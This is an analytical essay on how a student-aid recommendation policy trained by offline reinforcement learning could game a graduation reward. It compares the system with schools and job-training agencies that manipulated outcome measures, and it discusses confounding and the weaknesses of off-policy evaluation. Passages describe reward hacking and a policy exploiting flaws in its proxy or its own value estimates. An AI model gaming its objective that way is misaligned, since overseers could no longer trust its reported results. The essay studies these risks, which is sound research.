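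In the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that a trained policy does not seek reward by default. During training, the learning algorithm uses the reward to strengthen whatever computations led to the preceding actions. A policy would come to seek reward itself only if thoughts about reward had already guided its actions and had then been strengthened. For example, a program that never tries tampering with its score never receives the reward that would reinforce tampering. On this view, a designer should ask which habits a reward will strengthen rather than assume the trained policy will seek it.

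Russo's mathematics fits this description. He shows that when the reward is 1 or 0, a single step of REINFORCE, a basic method for training policies directly, points in the same direction as a step towards imitating the successful cases. The reward therefore determines which cases the policy imitates. Turner's argument is weaker for programs that plan by choosing the actions with the highest predicted reward.

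Q-learning is in between, because the student-aid network does estimate future reward and recommends the action with the highest estimate. But those estimates are fixed once training ends. If UFES began to count successful transfers as graduations, the policy would keep making the same recommendations until someone retrained it. Marklund and colleagues likewise observe that a system with frozen parameters does not explicitly optimise its objective while in use, although it may behave as if it did.

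However, reward hacking does not require a policy that has learned to pursue reward. If a university trains twenty policies and adopts the one with the highest estimated graduation rate, it selects for graduation regardless of what each policy has learned to pursue. Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking covers that choice because they count any search that tends towards a higher proxy return as optimisation.

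## What happened when schools and training agencies were judged on final outcomes

For decades, governments have judged schools, colleges and job-training agencies by a target much like the student-aid reward, under which each person counts as a success or a failure when the case closes. The score is usually a success rate:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf 1\!\left[x_i(T_i)\ge c\right].$$

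Here $S$ is the group of people who count toward the score, $T_i$ is the date on which person $i$'s case closes, $x_i(T_i)$ is what that person has achieved by then, and $c$ is the standard for success. An agency can raise its score by changing whom it serves, when it closes cases, what counts as success, or what people achieve. Governments set these targets to improve what people achieve, but economists have found agencies making all four kinds of change.

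### Training agencies that chose the closing date

The best evidence on closing dates comes from a US federal job-training programme set up under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. More than 620 local centres ran it, with wide freedom over whom to admit and how to train them. Centres that did well on a few performance measures received modest budget increases. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, follow these measures through repeated revisions.

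The programme was meant to give disadvantaged people skills that would raise their earnings. The true benefit to a trainee is what she earns from the start of training onwards, minus what she would have earned without it. Nobody can observe the second amount. The government ran a randomised experiment at 16 centres, barring the control group from the programme for 18 months, but the experiment took seven years and cost over $21 million by one estimate.

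The Department of Labor therefore relied mainly on an immediately available proxy, the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case. A trainee who would have found the same job without training counted as a full success. To allow for this, the department gave each centre its own target, based partly on the local job market and the kinds of people it enrolled.

Trainees might take several courses one after another, so training had no natural end and staff decided when to close each case. Under the previous programme, some centres had kept cases open for two or three years after last contact, apparently to avoid reporting failures. The department now required centres to close a case after 90 days without services.

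If a trainee had a job on the last day of training, staff typically closed the case then. If she found one in the next 90 days, they closed it as soon as she started work. If she found none, they waited until the last permitted day. Courty and Marschke calculate that the average employment rate would have been 20% lower if centres had reported it on the last day of training. Taken as a proportion, that means a centre reporting 65% would otherwise have reported 52%. The difference is 13 trainees in every hundred who had no job when training ended but found one within the next 90 days. Trainees often moved in and out of work, so some of those jobs may have been brief.

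Waiting could also have been good practice, since it gives people time to look for work. Courty and Marschke reject this as a full explanation because of what centres did at the end of the financial year. Centres that beat their annual target received an award, and the count then restarted from zero. Suppose a centre has a target of 64%, has closed 200 cases and still has ten idle trainees without jobs.

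| Successes among the 200 closed cases | Rate if the ten cases stay open | Rate if the centre closes them now | Better choice for the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 75.0% | 71.4% | Close them, since the award is safe |
| 130 | 65.0% | 61.9% | Keep them open, to save the award |
| 100 | 50.0% | 47.6% | Close them, since the award is already lost |

The centres behaved much like this, tending to close unemployed trainees' cases sooner when they were doing very well or very badly against the target. Trainees' needs seem unlikely to depend on their centre's performance.

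Manipulating closing dates misled the department, and Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, conclude that it also had a negative effect on the programme's true goal. Centres that manipulated the dates most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee, which they attribute to tracking idle cases taking staff time away from training. A comparison between centres cannot fully establish that the manipulation caused the smaller gains, because badly run centres might both train people poorly and manipulate dates more.

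### A later measurement date

In 1990 the department changed the measures to count trainees' employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed, partly because federal auditors had found that centres favoured quick job placement over training with lasting benefits. A longer window makes the choice of closing date less important, because happening to be in work for one week is no longer enough to count as a success.

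In early 1994, Courty and Marschke surveyed the centres that had taken part in the earlier experiment. Thirteen of the 16 participated, and nine of the 11 managers who answered the relevant questions said staff now monitored people until the three months were over. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing during that time, and staff pressed employers to keep trainees on until the third month. Every manager said that after the three months they offered no more counselling or placement and did not contact the person again.

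Some of this help may have led to lasting jobs, and the managers answered by phone, mostly from memory. Still, staff stopped helping when the measurement stopped. Courty and Marschke suggest that the new measures may only have moved the centres' attention forward by three months.

A cost measure had a similar problem. It divided a centre's spending by the number of trainees in work when their cases closed. Budgets were fixed, so a centre could improve its figure only by having more trainees in work at closure. With a budget of $1 million, raising the number from 200 to 250 would lower the cost per job from $5,000 to $4,000, even if the extra jobs lasted only a week. The department also phased out this measure in 1990, because it had discouraged longer training.

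Courty and Marschke describe a cycle in which officials set a measure, local staff learn how to influence it, and officials eventually find out and revise the measure. They found no evidence that politics or lobbying caused the changes, though they cannot rule it out. Revision was slow, since the main measures lasted for most of the programme's first decade.

Even with honest reporting, the programme's short-run measures would have been poor guides to its long-run effects. *The Performance of Performance Standards*, by Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, found that the two were only weakly related, and sometimes negatively. Where the relation was negative, centres with better scores tended to do less for their trainees' later earnings.

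### Choosing whom to serve

An agency can also improve its success rate by choosing people who were likely to succeed anyway, which economists call cream-skimming. Suppose a college admits 600 students with a 70% chance of graduating and 400 with a 45% chance. Its expected graduation rate is 60%. If it replaces 200 of the second group with students like the first, the rate rises to 65%, although nobody's chance of graduating has changed.

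Performance-based funding, in which a state ties part of a public college's budget to results such as degrees awarded, has given American colleges a reason to be more selective. *Performance-Based Funding in American Higher Education* (Ortagus, Kelchen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the research, giving most weight to studies with strong designs for identifying cause and effect. It found compelling evidence that these policies restrict access and disadvantage underserved students. The Canadian Association of University Teachers' *New study finds flaws in performance based funding* summarises a review of more than 50 American studies that reached the same conclusion, that colleges became more selective to improve their figures.

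In job training, selection seems to have done less harm. Heckman and colleagues estimate that cream-skimming had little effect on the programme's efficiency in either direction. This fits their finding about the measures. If the people most likely to have a job when their case closes are not especially likely to gain or lose from training, choosing them barely changes the total gain, though it can still be unfair to those left out.

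Officials can counteract selection by lowering the target for agencies that enrol people who are harder to place. Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008) found that when the training programme's rules made particular groups more attractive to enrol, centres took in more people from those groups, including members with weaker prospects than those they had accepted before. Changing the incentives therefore reduced the selection they had caused.

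State schools usually cannot choose their pupils, but they can choose which ones get the most attention. Under No Child Left Behind, a 2002 US federal law, schools faced sanctions if too few pupils reached a set level of proficiency. A pupil who improved a lot but stayed just below that level did not add to the number who passed. If the pass mark is 60 and extra teaching adds five points, a pupil at 57 will now pass, but the result will not change for a pupil at 35 or 80.

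Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, tested whether schools responded to this incentive. They compared Chicago pupils who took the state's fifth-grade test in 2002, after the law had passed, with those who took it a year earlier, adjusting for third-grade scores. Scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range. The lowest-scoring pupils made no gains, and the evidence for the highest-scoring was mixed. The pattern was similar after Chicago introduced its own accountability scheme in 1996.

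These results come from one city, and part of any gain on a test with consequences may reflect coaching for that test. Neal and Schanzenbach also infer from pupils' scores where teachers directed their effort, which is reasonable because a general improvement in teaching should have helped the weakest pupils too. The middle group's gains may well be real learning, in which case the reform changed both which pupils teachers focused on and the outcome.

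### Lowering the standard for success

A college that sets its own exams can raise its graduation rate by marking more generously. Many American colleges require an average of 2.0 (a C) for a degree. If every mark rises by a third of a grade, a student whose average would have been 1.8 finishes with 2.1 and can graduate without learning any more.

Denning, Eide and colleagues (2022), in *Why Have College Completion Rates Increased?*, conclude that grade inflation explains most of the rise in American college completion since the 1990s. In national surveys of students and the records of nine large public universities, grade averages had been rising, and a student's average strongly predicted graduation. Changes in the student population and in colleges' resources explained little or nothing. *Lower Bars, Higher College GPAs*, their 2022 magazine article on the research, adds that trends in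 school preparation and in paid work during college would have predicted fewer graduates.

Denning and colleagues tested whether grades were rising because students were learning more, using data from a public liberal arts college that had set identical exams in different years. Students who did equally well on these exams received higher course grades in later years. This is strong evidence of more generous marking, but only at one college.

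The national conclusion also depends on how much higher grades themselves cause students to graduate. Students with high averages graduate more often partly because they are better prepared and more motivated. An extra 0.3 points from a lenient examiner does not make a student better prepared or more motivated, so it may raise the chance of graduating by less than the usual difference between two students whose averages are 0.3 apart. In that case, grade inflation would explain less of the rise than the calculation implies. Grade inflation would still help students just below a minimum average, and encouraging grades might persuade others to stay.

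This research shows that a graduation rate can rise a great deal for reasons other than learning, and that a university looking only at the rate would not notice. It does not show that colleges lowered standards to meet a graduation target. Completion began rising in the 1990s, but many states adopted or revived performance funding only in the 2010s. Staff may have had other reasons to mark generously, such as student complaints or competition for enrolment.

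Another way to lower the standard is to offer a shorter qualification. InformEdStates, a research project on state funding of colleges, reviewed studies from 1998 to 2020 and lists a shift towards shorter programmes as one of the three main unintended consequences. Suppose a college with 1,000 places takes 500 new students a year onto a two-year degree and graduates 40% of them, for 200 degrees a year. With half-year certificates and a 70% completion rate, the same places would yield 1,400 awards a year. A formula that counted every award equally would score the certificates seven times as high. Whether students lose depends on what they would otherwise have done, because a certificate is worth more than an unfinished degree.

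### Evidence of real gains

American high schools are the best evidence that outcome targets can do more than produce better-looking figures. No Child Left Behind also held schools accountable for graduation. In *Is the rise in high school graduation rates real?*, Harris, Liu and colleagues (2023) find that publicly reported graduation rates rose by 10 to 18 percentage points over about two decades, and they attribute part of the increase to the law. They looked for signs that schools had manipulated the figures because the law's timing had made many people suspicious of the rise.

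To separate the effect of accountability from everything else that changed, researchers compared districts in the same state at different distances from its graduation threshold. Districts below or near the threshold were under more pressure than those far above it. Graduation rates rose more where the pressure was greater, which is better evidence that accountability had an effect than the national trend alone.

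If lower standards explained the rise in graduation, it should have been smaller in states where pupils also had to pass a state exam to graduate, because a lenient teacher cannot pass a pupil in a state exam. Harris and colleagues found no such pattern, nor did they find signs of lower standards in trends in the GED, an alternative certificate earned by exam. In Louisiana, they used individual pupils' records to study credit recovery, in which pupils make up a failed course, often quickly and online. Its use had increased, which suggests some lowering of standards, but they calculate in their working paper that the effect was far too small to explain the rise.

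They also considered tricks that improve only one school's figures. A school that persuades a struggling pupil to move elsewhere raises its own rate, but the pupil still counts in the national total, so such tricks can make some schools look better than they are but can't explain a national increase. *Are America's rising high school graduation rates real*, a Brookings summary of the research, points to an unusually sharp change in national data. The share of people aged 18 to 24 who had completed high school, with either an ordinary diploma or a GED, had stayed at around 85% for decades, then began to climb quickly after 2001.

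Harris and colleagues conclude that some behaviour was strategic but that people's knowledge and skills also increased substantially, with accountability as a key contributor. The conclusion about skills rests largely on ruling out lower standards, so it is less direct than the finding on graduation. Harris, a professor at Tulane University, has also commented in a *New York Times* article that accountability systems of any kind put pressure on schools to improve the metrics (quoted in Tulane University, 2026).

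The high-school and college results are compatible. Many high schools faced outside checks on what a diploma meant, including state exams, whereas colleges usually set and mark their own exams. A standard is easier to lower when the institution that benefits also controls it. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it directly.

Performance-based college funding had much smaller effects. Ortagus and colleagues found that its effects on retention and graduation ranged from none to modestly positive. InformEdStates reports in another brief that adopting such funding does not typically improve the completion figures it rewards. Shin, Shim and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion from 36 articles. They also found no improvement in equity, though they suggest that states that kept the policy for more than seven consecutive years may have seen some benefit.

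These weak effects may partly reflect weak incentives. *New Evidence on the Evolution and Landscape of Performance Funding* describes performance funding as a relatively weak incentive, with only a small share of funding at stake in most states and none in some states that have the policy in law. But the training centres also competed for modest awards, and they still chose carefully when to close files. A plausible reason for the difference is that holding a file open takes little effort, while teaching more students well enough to graduate takes money and years of work.

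Stronger incentives have produced mixed responses. Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied private agencies in the Netherlands that helped unemployed and disabled people find work between 2002 and 2005, when contracts moved from paying partly for results to paying only for results. They compared groups before and after the change and found that agencies selected easier clients and manipulated the system in other ways, but that this had little effect on placement rates. Paying only for results increased placements, the outcome the contracts paid for, among the more employable clients, but the jobs did not last longer.

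### Which responses a learned policy could copy

The student-aid policy has far fewer ways to raise its score than these institutions had, but only because its list of actions is short.

Suppose a training agency built a similar system with two actions, closing a case or waiting another day, and a reward of 1 if the trainee had a job at closing. For a trainee in work, closing now is worth 1, and waiting is worth less because she might lose the job. For a trainee without work, closing is worth 0, and with γ = 1, waiting is worth her chance of finding a job before day 90. That chance was about 27% at the end of training in the earlier example, where 13 of the 48 unemployed trainees found jobs by then. The policy with the highest value therefore closes a case when the trainee has a job and otherwise waits, as the caseworkers did. It would not copy their behaviour at the end of the year, because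 a reward for each trainee has no annual target. If the agency instead based the reward on the annual award, and the state included the centre's running total, that behaviour would also raise the expected reward.

The student-aid policy cannot close cases, and it cannot improve its score by getting rid of weak students. An institution can raise its success rate by removing likely failures from the group it counts, but De Lima and Krohling's reward gives a 0 to every student who leaves, so pushing someone out never raises the score. The policy could still give some students more attention than others. If the university had few places, a policy maximising total graduations would concentrate them on the students whose chances would rise most, as with students A and B. In Chicago those were probably the pupils just below the line, but among university students it could be a different group.

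The policy cannot change marks, but a university might give it an action with a similar effect. If credit recovery were an eleventh action and raised the chance of graduation more than the other ten in some cluster, the policy would recommend it to every student in that cluster, however little they learned from it. Schools have other reasons for restraint, such as teachers' pride and parents' complaints, whereas only the reward determines what the policy recommends. In this respect, the field evidence could understate how often a policy would recommend a harmful action on its list.

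The short-lived fixes are the closest match to UFES, whose rules provide for help with transport, food and housing. Training centres paid for childcare and transport to keep people in work until the third month. Unlike a job, which can end the week after someone counts it, a degree is permanent, so aid that helps a student graduate has a lasting result even if the aid stops the next day.

The university that runs the system has all the powers that the policy lacks. If its leaders promise that the new system will raise graduation, examiners may feel pressure to mark more generously, and the resulting rise in graduation would look like the effect of better recommendations. UFES could check for this with the test that Denning and colleagues used. It would set identical exams in a few large courses before and after introducing the system, and see whether students with the same exam scores received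 higher grades afterwards.

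## What a policy learns from past records scored only at the end

The student-aid program could make poor recommendations even with a perfectly worded graduation reward, because it maximises only an estimate of the graduation rate. The estimate is calculated from records of what staff did and how each case ended, and it can be wrong in ways that no change to the reward would fix.

### How a final reward travels back through the terms

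Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions contributed to a later result. Suppose two students, Ana and Bruno, enrol in a three-term degree. Both start in cluster 1 and move to cluster 2. Ana gets a study plan in term 1 and rent support in term 2, then spends term 3 in cluster 3 with no aid and graduates. Bruno gets no aid at any point, moves to cluster 4 and drops out. Q-learning starts with every value at 0 and, in each round, recalculates every value from the previous round's values. This example sets γ to 0.99.

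| Action on record | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term 3, Ana: no aid in cluster 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Term 3, Bruno: no aid in cluster 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Term 2, Ana: rent support in cluster 2 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Term 2, Bruno: no aid in cluster 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Term 1, Ana: study plan in cluster 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Term 1, Bruno: no aid in cluster 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

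Bruno dropped out, but his first term has the same value as Ana's because both students reached cluster 2, and an action's value depends on the best that can follow it. The program therefore attributes the whole difference between them to the rent support. That is correct if the cluster label contains everything relevant to the future. But if the study plan taught Ana habits that helped her in term 3, the plan gets no credit for them, because the label does not record habits.

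A simpler method would give every action the final result of its own record. Ana's study plan would then be worth about 1 and Bruno's lack of one would be worth 0, but every other action in each student's record would get the same value. Two students are too few to decide between the methods, and because the reward comes only at the end, the earlier terms contain no other evidence about success.

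The real data have the same problem on a larger scale. Only 1,342 of the 13,150 semesters end a case, so each final result has to serve as evidence about nearly ten decisions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the graduation rate from 60% to 65%, even a fair experiment would need almost 1,500 students in each group, more than the whole dataset contains.

### A helpful study plan that looks harmful

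Records from more students would fix the shortage of outcomes but not confounding, a misleading link between an action and a result that arises when something else influences both. For example, if advisers give a study plan mostly to students in serious trouble, the plan can look harmful even if it helps.

| | Students | Given the plan | Graduate with the plan | Graduate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
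| Mild trouble | 100 | 10 | 85% | 80% |
| Serious trouble | 100 | 80 | 40% | 30% |

The plan helps both groups. Of the 90 students who receive it, about 8.5 from the first group and 32 from the second graduate, or 45%. Of the 110 who do not, 72 from the first group and 6 from the second graduate, or 71%. A learner whose state does not distinguish the two groups can compare only these overall rates, so it learns not to recommend the plan.

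It would then forecast that 71% of students will graduate, but only 55% would, because the graduation rates without the plan are 80% and 30%. Current practice achieves 59%, and giving everyone the plan would achieve 62.5%. The reward is correct throughout this example. With ten times as many records, the program would estimate 45% and 71% more precisely but still make the same mistake.

The student-aid system is exposed to this error. If its study plan is the one in the UFES rules, students received it for reasons such as repeated failure or an abandoned semester. The ten features describe only the degree and a single term, so they do not directly record either reason. Clustering then discards more detail, so two students with the same label could easily differ in what led staff to give one of them a plan.

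*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) describes the same pattern in medicine. Doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively, and those patients die most often. If the state doesn't record how ill patients were, never treating anyone can look like a good policy.

Decisions near the end of life can also mislead a program. Doctors may stop vasopressors because a patient has recovered, or because the patient is dying and care has shifted to comfort. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) notes that intensive-care records contain no label to distinguish the two. It cites studies in which the share of deaths that followed withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment ranged from 0% to 84%. A program that imitates doctors could learn from such records to stop vasopressors in failing patients, while one that learns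 from survival could attribute the deaths to stopping them.

### Actions that hardly anyone received

A different error arises when the records contain few examples of an action, or none. Suppose all ten actions in a cluster lead to graduation 60% of the time, and staff gave each to 15 students. By luck alone, the highest of the ten observed rates will be about 79% on average, and Q-learning selects the action with that rate. It then passes the inflated figure back to the previous term, where it may add to another overestimate. Using two copies of the network reduces this problem but does not remove it, because both copies are trained on the same students' records.

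The network extrapolates a value from other cases even for an action that nobody in the records received, and an offline learner cannot correct that value by trying the action.

Ji and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician, the sepsis program that Sivaraman and colleagues tested on doctors, and found recommendations supported by very few cases. One of its states occurred 632 times in the training data. Doctors' most common choice there, made 161 times, was 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The program recommended 848 ml and a substantial vasopressor dose, which doctors had chosen six times. Six patients could easily all survive by chance, since this would happen 53% of the time if each had a 90% chance of survival.

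One patient in that state was recovering well from heart surgery. Her doctors had already reduced or stopped both treatments, and restarting them could have overloaded her with fluid. In some of the program's simulated futures, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor, which no hospital would allow. Ji and colleagues chose this case because the recommendation was so unusual, so it is not typical of the program's advice. Only 15 states had a recommended action that doctors chose at most 1% of the time.

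Pessimistic algorithms lower the estimated value of actions with little evidence. One common penalty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the action occurs in that state. Suppose 62% of the 400 students given one kind of aid graduate, as do all four students given another. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the first scores 0.62 − 0.05 = 0.57 and the second 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the program recommends the first. Other pessimistic methods forbid rare actions or penalise departures from the behaviour policy.

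Pessimism does not help with confounding. In the study-plan example, the penalties for 90 and 110 students are 0.11 and 0.10, so the plan scores about 0.34 and going without it scores 0.61. In the review *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) makes the general point that conservative algorithms reduce extrapolation beyond the data but cannot recover causal effects that the data do not identify.

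De Lima and Krohling used an ordinary Dueling Double DQN with no pessimistic penalty. They suggest that algorithms which stay closer to the behaviour policy could reduce overestimation.

### When the wrong reward still produces a good policy

Pessimism can influence a policy so strongly that the reward barely matters. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained pessimistic programs on records of a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward quickly without falling. They replaced the true reward with zeros, random numbers, or its negative. The resulting policies often did much better than both the policy that produced the data and a direct imitation of it. A few did better than policies trained on the true reward.

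None of the false rewards favours staying upright, but each record stops when the robot falls, so long records come from robots that stayed up. A pessimistic program avoids situations the records don't cover, which here means it avoids falling. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct. They prove that offline learning can find a nearly optimal policy from a wrong reward if the algorithm is pessimistic enough and the data have a positive bias. Positive bias means roughly that any policy that stays within the recorded situations performs well.

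Such a bias can arise because experts produced the data or because someone cut the failed attempts short. In the first case the program has few alternatives to choose from, and in the second the records stop where attempts fail. The experiments covered about 16,000 trained programs and five algorithms, and included cases without this bias. When the records came from many different policies, a program could stay within them and still do badly, and training on wrong rewards usually gave worse results than training on the true one. For another simulated robot, every record was 1,000 steps long, and programs trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

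A university system's reward would therefore matter little if advisers were already close to the best possible practice and the program stayed close to what they did. The student-aid program is not in that position, because it has no pessimistic penalty and its data mark dropout as a known ending worth 0. Li and colleagues, by contrast, removed the markers for falls when they trained the hopping robot on wrong rewards. With a graduation reward of zero, every recorded result would be worth 0 and the program would have no basis for preferring one action over another.

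Li and colleagues also warn that the bias can work against what the user wants. If the longest student records belonged to people who stayed enrolled until the last permitted term and never graduated, a survival instinct could favour keeping students enrolled without graduating, even with a correct reward.

Their experiment suggests a simple check for any pessimistic system. A university could shuffle the graduation results among the students, train a second policy, and compare the two policies by some independent measure. If the second policy does about as well as the first, the first policy's success is little evidence that graduation was the right reward.

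### Estimating a new policy from old records

That comparison requires judging a policy nobody has used. Off-policy evaluation does this by using records produced by one policy to estimate how another would perform. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) is a guide to this kind of evaluation that uses sepsis as its example.

The most direct method, importance sampling, looks for past cases in which staff happened to do what the new policy would have done. If π is the new policy and $\pi_0$ the behaviour policy, each student receives the weight

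$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

and the estimate is the average of each weight times the return. A student whose treatment was rare under the old policy but would be common under the new one stands in for many others.

Suppose the new policy is deterministic, as the student-aid policy is, and in each of ten terms staff had a one-half chance of choosing the action it recommends. A student's weight is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, if staff chose the recommended action in every term, and 0 otherwise. Only about one student in 1,024 would have a nonzero weight, so the expected number among 1,342 students is about 1.3.

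If no student's record matches the policy's recommendations in all ten terms, which has a 27% chance of happening, the estimated graduation rate is 0. If one student matches and graduates, the estimate is 1,024/1,342, or 76%. If two do, it is 153%. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) calls this the curse of horizon, because the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The problem is much milder for a policy close to current practice. If staff chose the recommended action 90% of the time, about 470 of the 1,342 students would match in all ten terms.

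Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of students keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. If only one student matches, though, the estimate is always either 0 or 100%. Researchers summarise this problem with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which equals the number of students when all weights are equal and 1 when a single student has all the weight.

Fitted Q evaluation avoids the long product of weights. It works like Q-learning, except that it uses the value of the action the new policy would choose next instead of the highest value available. As Jiang and Xie explain, the data need to cover only the states and actions the policy would reach, not whole sequences of them. But the method assumes that the state is complete and that the fitted function can represent the true values.

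Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches by starting with a model's forecast and using importance weights to correct its errors. These corrections can also be extreme. For a single decision, if the model forecasts a 60% chance that a student will graduate, and a student with a weight of 2 does graduate, the corrected figure is 0.6 + 2 × 0.4, or 1.4. Such figures should average out over many students, but not over just a few.

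None of these methods detects the confounding in the study-plan example. Without information on how serious each student's trouble is, all three estimate that 71% of students would graduate if none were given the plan, when the true figure is 55%. An evaluator that uses the same incomplete state as the learner repeats the learner's mistake, so agreement between the methods does not show that their estimates are right. Zhao treats agreement between estimators as a diagnostic because they may share the same false assumptions.

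### The dispute over the AI Clinician

An argument about the AI Clinician concerned both confounding and importance weights. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced the system in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The system sorts patients into 750 states, chooses among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose, and receives +100 if the patient survives for 90 days and −100 if not. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions and kept the one with the highest estimated value, which was well above the estimate for the doctors.

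In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed that a policy of giving no drugs at all also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 runs. They argued that the evaluation ignores difficult cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but it has almost no weight in the program's score if the program would have treated that patient differently.

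In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues agreed that the zero-drug estimate is misleading because it includes only patients who never received either drug, who were the healthiest. They denied that their program benefited in the same way. On average it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave, so it had not succeeded by withholding that drug. They also wrote that the program could choose only actions doctors had taken fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had made the same choice more than 5% of the time.

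Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version of the system on 5,366 patients. They described one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while the program advised no treatment. As Komorowski and colleagues replied, this is weak evidence about the original system, because it is a single case and both the model and the patients were different.

The criticism of the evaluation is harder to dismiss. Everyone involved accepts that the method can rate a policy too highly by giving weight mainly to healthier patients. The program's higher vasopressor doses rule out the simplest version of that error, but the estimate still depends on patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the program would have, and those patients may have been unusual in other ways. *Position* (2024), a later paper on sepsis, found that results changed with the evaluation method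 and problem set-up, and that random policies sometimes beat trained ones.

Komorowski and colleagues chose 90-day survival as the reward because it is what matters to patients, and few people would disagree. The main weakness is that it is unclear whether the program found a policy that improves survival.

### Results of the student-aid system

De Lima and Krohling evaluated their policies with two doubly robust methods. They divided each estimate by the value of the behaviour policy, so a score of 1 means the new policy has the same estimated value as the behaviour policy. Sequential weighted doubly robust estimation (SWDR) gave about 1.5. MAGIC, which blends that estimate with a model's predictions, gave about 1. The pattern was similar with either clustering algorithm.

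If half of the students in the records graduated, a score of 1.5 would mean raising the graduation rate to roughly 75%. At 67%, the average completion rate implied by the OECD figure, it would mean that practically everyone graduates. It is hard to believe that reassigning existing kinds of aid could produce a gain that large.

The MAGIC result of 1 is more consistent with no gain. MAGIC weights its components to minimise estimated total error, so it relies less on importance weights when they are unstable. One of those components is the SWDR figure of 1.5, so a weighted average of 1 means that the others average 1 or less.

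De Lima and Krohling summarise the two results as "roughly 1.0 to 1.5 times" the reward of the behaviour policy. The true value may lie outside this range, because both methods could overestimate it, for instance if staff gave study plans to students whose difficulties the clusters do not record. The error bands on the paper's graphs come from three trials per clustering method, all with records of the same students, so the bands mainly reflect variation in clustering and training. De Lima and Krohling say that overestimation means the policy is not guaranteed to be effective, and that it may explain the gap between the two estimates.

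Nearly all the recommendations were for two of the ten actions. De Lima and Krohling suggest that the other eight may do nothing to improve graduation, or may be too rare in the data for the program to learn when to use them. Confounding is a third possibility, because a kind of aid that staff reserved for struggling students would look ineffective. Depending on the explanation, the university might drop useless aid, try rare aid on more students, or keep aid that works but looks ineffective.

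### What evaluators ask for in 2026

Zhao arranges the evidence for a medical policy as a ladder with six rungs, where higher rungs depend on lower ones: formulating the problem, identifying effects from the data, estimating the policy's value, stress testing, prospective study and monitoring after launch. The student-aid study reached the third rung by using two estimators and comparing the policy with current practice, but it did not first examine why staff had chosen each kind of aid, which is part of the second rung. Zhao also asks researchers to report the effective sample size and compare the policy with simple alternatives. At UFES, one alternative would be to give everyone the most common form of aid.

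*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how a small apparent gain can disappear under such checks. The study used records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. A program chose among six drug strategies at two points, early in treatment and at discharge. The final reward came mainly from each patient's disability three months later, on a scale from 0 to 6. Even with only two decisions, the effective sample size for importance sampling was 0.21% of the nominal one, equivalent to about 94 patients in the full group, so Rhee relied on fitted Q evaluation. In about 450 training runs, the improvement estimated from the learners' own action values was between 5 and 131 times higher than the estimate from this separate evaluation.

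At first the program seemed slightly better than doctors, by 0.0069 on the reward scale. With an added penalty for early deterioration, the gain was 0.0101 and highly statistically significant. Rhee suspected that the final reward mostly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. To test this, he trained a model to predict disability from information recorded before treatment, and rewarded the program only for results better than predicted. After he adjusted the early penalty in the same way, the gain fell to 0.0025, which was not statistically significant.

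In the study-plan example, Rhee's adjustment gets the direction of the plan's effect right but not its size. A prediction based only on how serious the trouble is would be 80.5% for the first group and 38% for the second. On average, students with the plan then do 2.3 points better than predicted, and students without it do 1.9 points worse. This puts the plan's benefit at about 4 points, although its true effects are 5 and 10 points. The adjustment misses part of the benefit because the predictions come from students who had already received the plan. Rhee estimates that his method absorbs about a quarter of a treatment's effect, and calls it a stress test rather than a measure of benefit. The method also requires a record of how serious the trouble was.

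The cause of the fall is less certain than Rhee's title suggests. Subtracting a prediction made before treatment lowers the true value of both policies by the same amount, so a perfect evaluation would show the same gap between them as before. The fall therefore points to errors in the evaluation, which had counted differences in severity as effects of treatment. But in the main analysis, the adjusted reward also omitted extra terms for death and excellent recovery, so adjusting for severity was not the only change. In a second analysis without that complication, of disability after one year in 35,744 patients, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

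Some research now separates learning from evaluation more strictly. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) held back 500 patients for the final test and fitted its evaluation models separately from the one that selected treatments. It also analysed 571 patients from a hospital in Beijing. These steps make it less likely that a policy is merely exploiting errors in its own value estimates, but both kinds of model can still make the same error when the reason for a treatment was not recorded.

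### Evaluating with the reward that trained the policy

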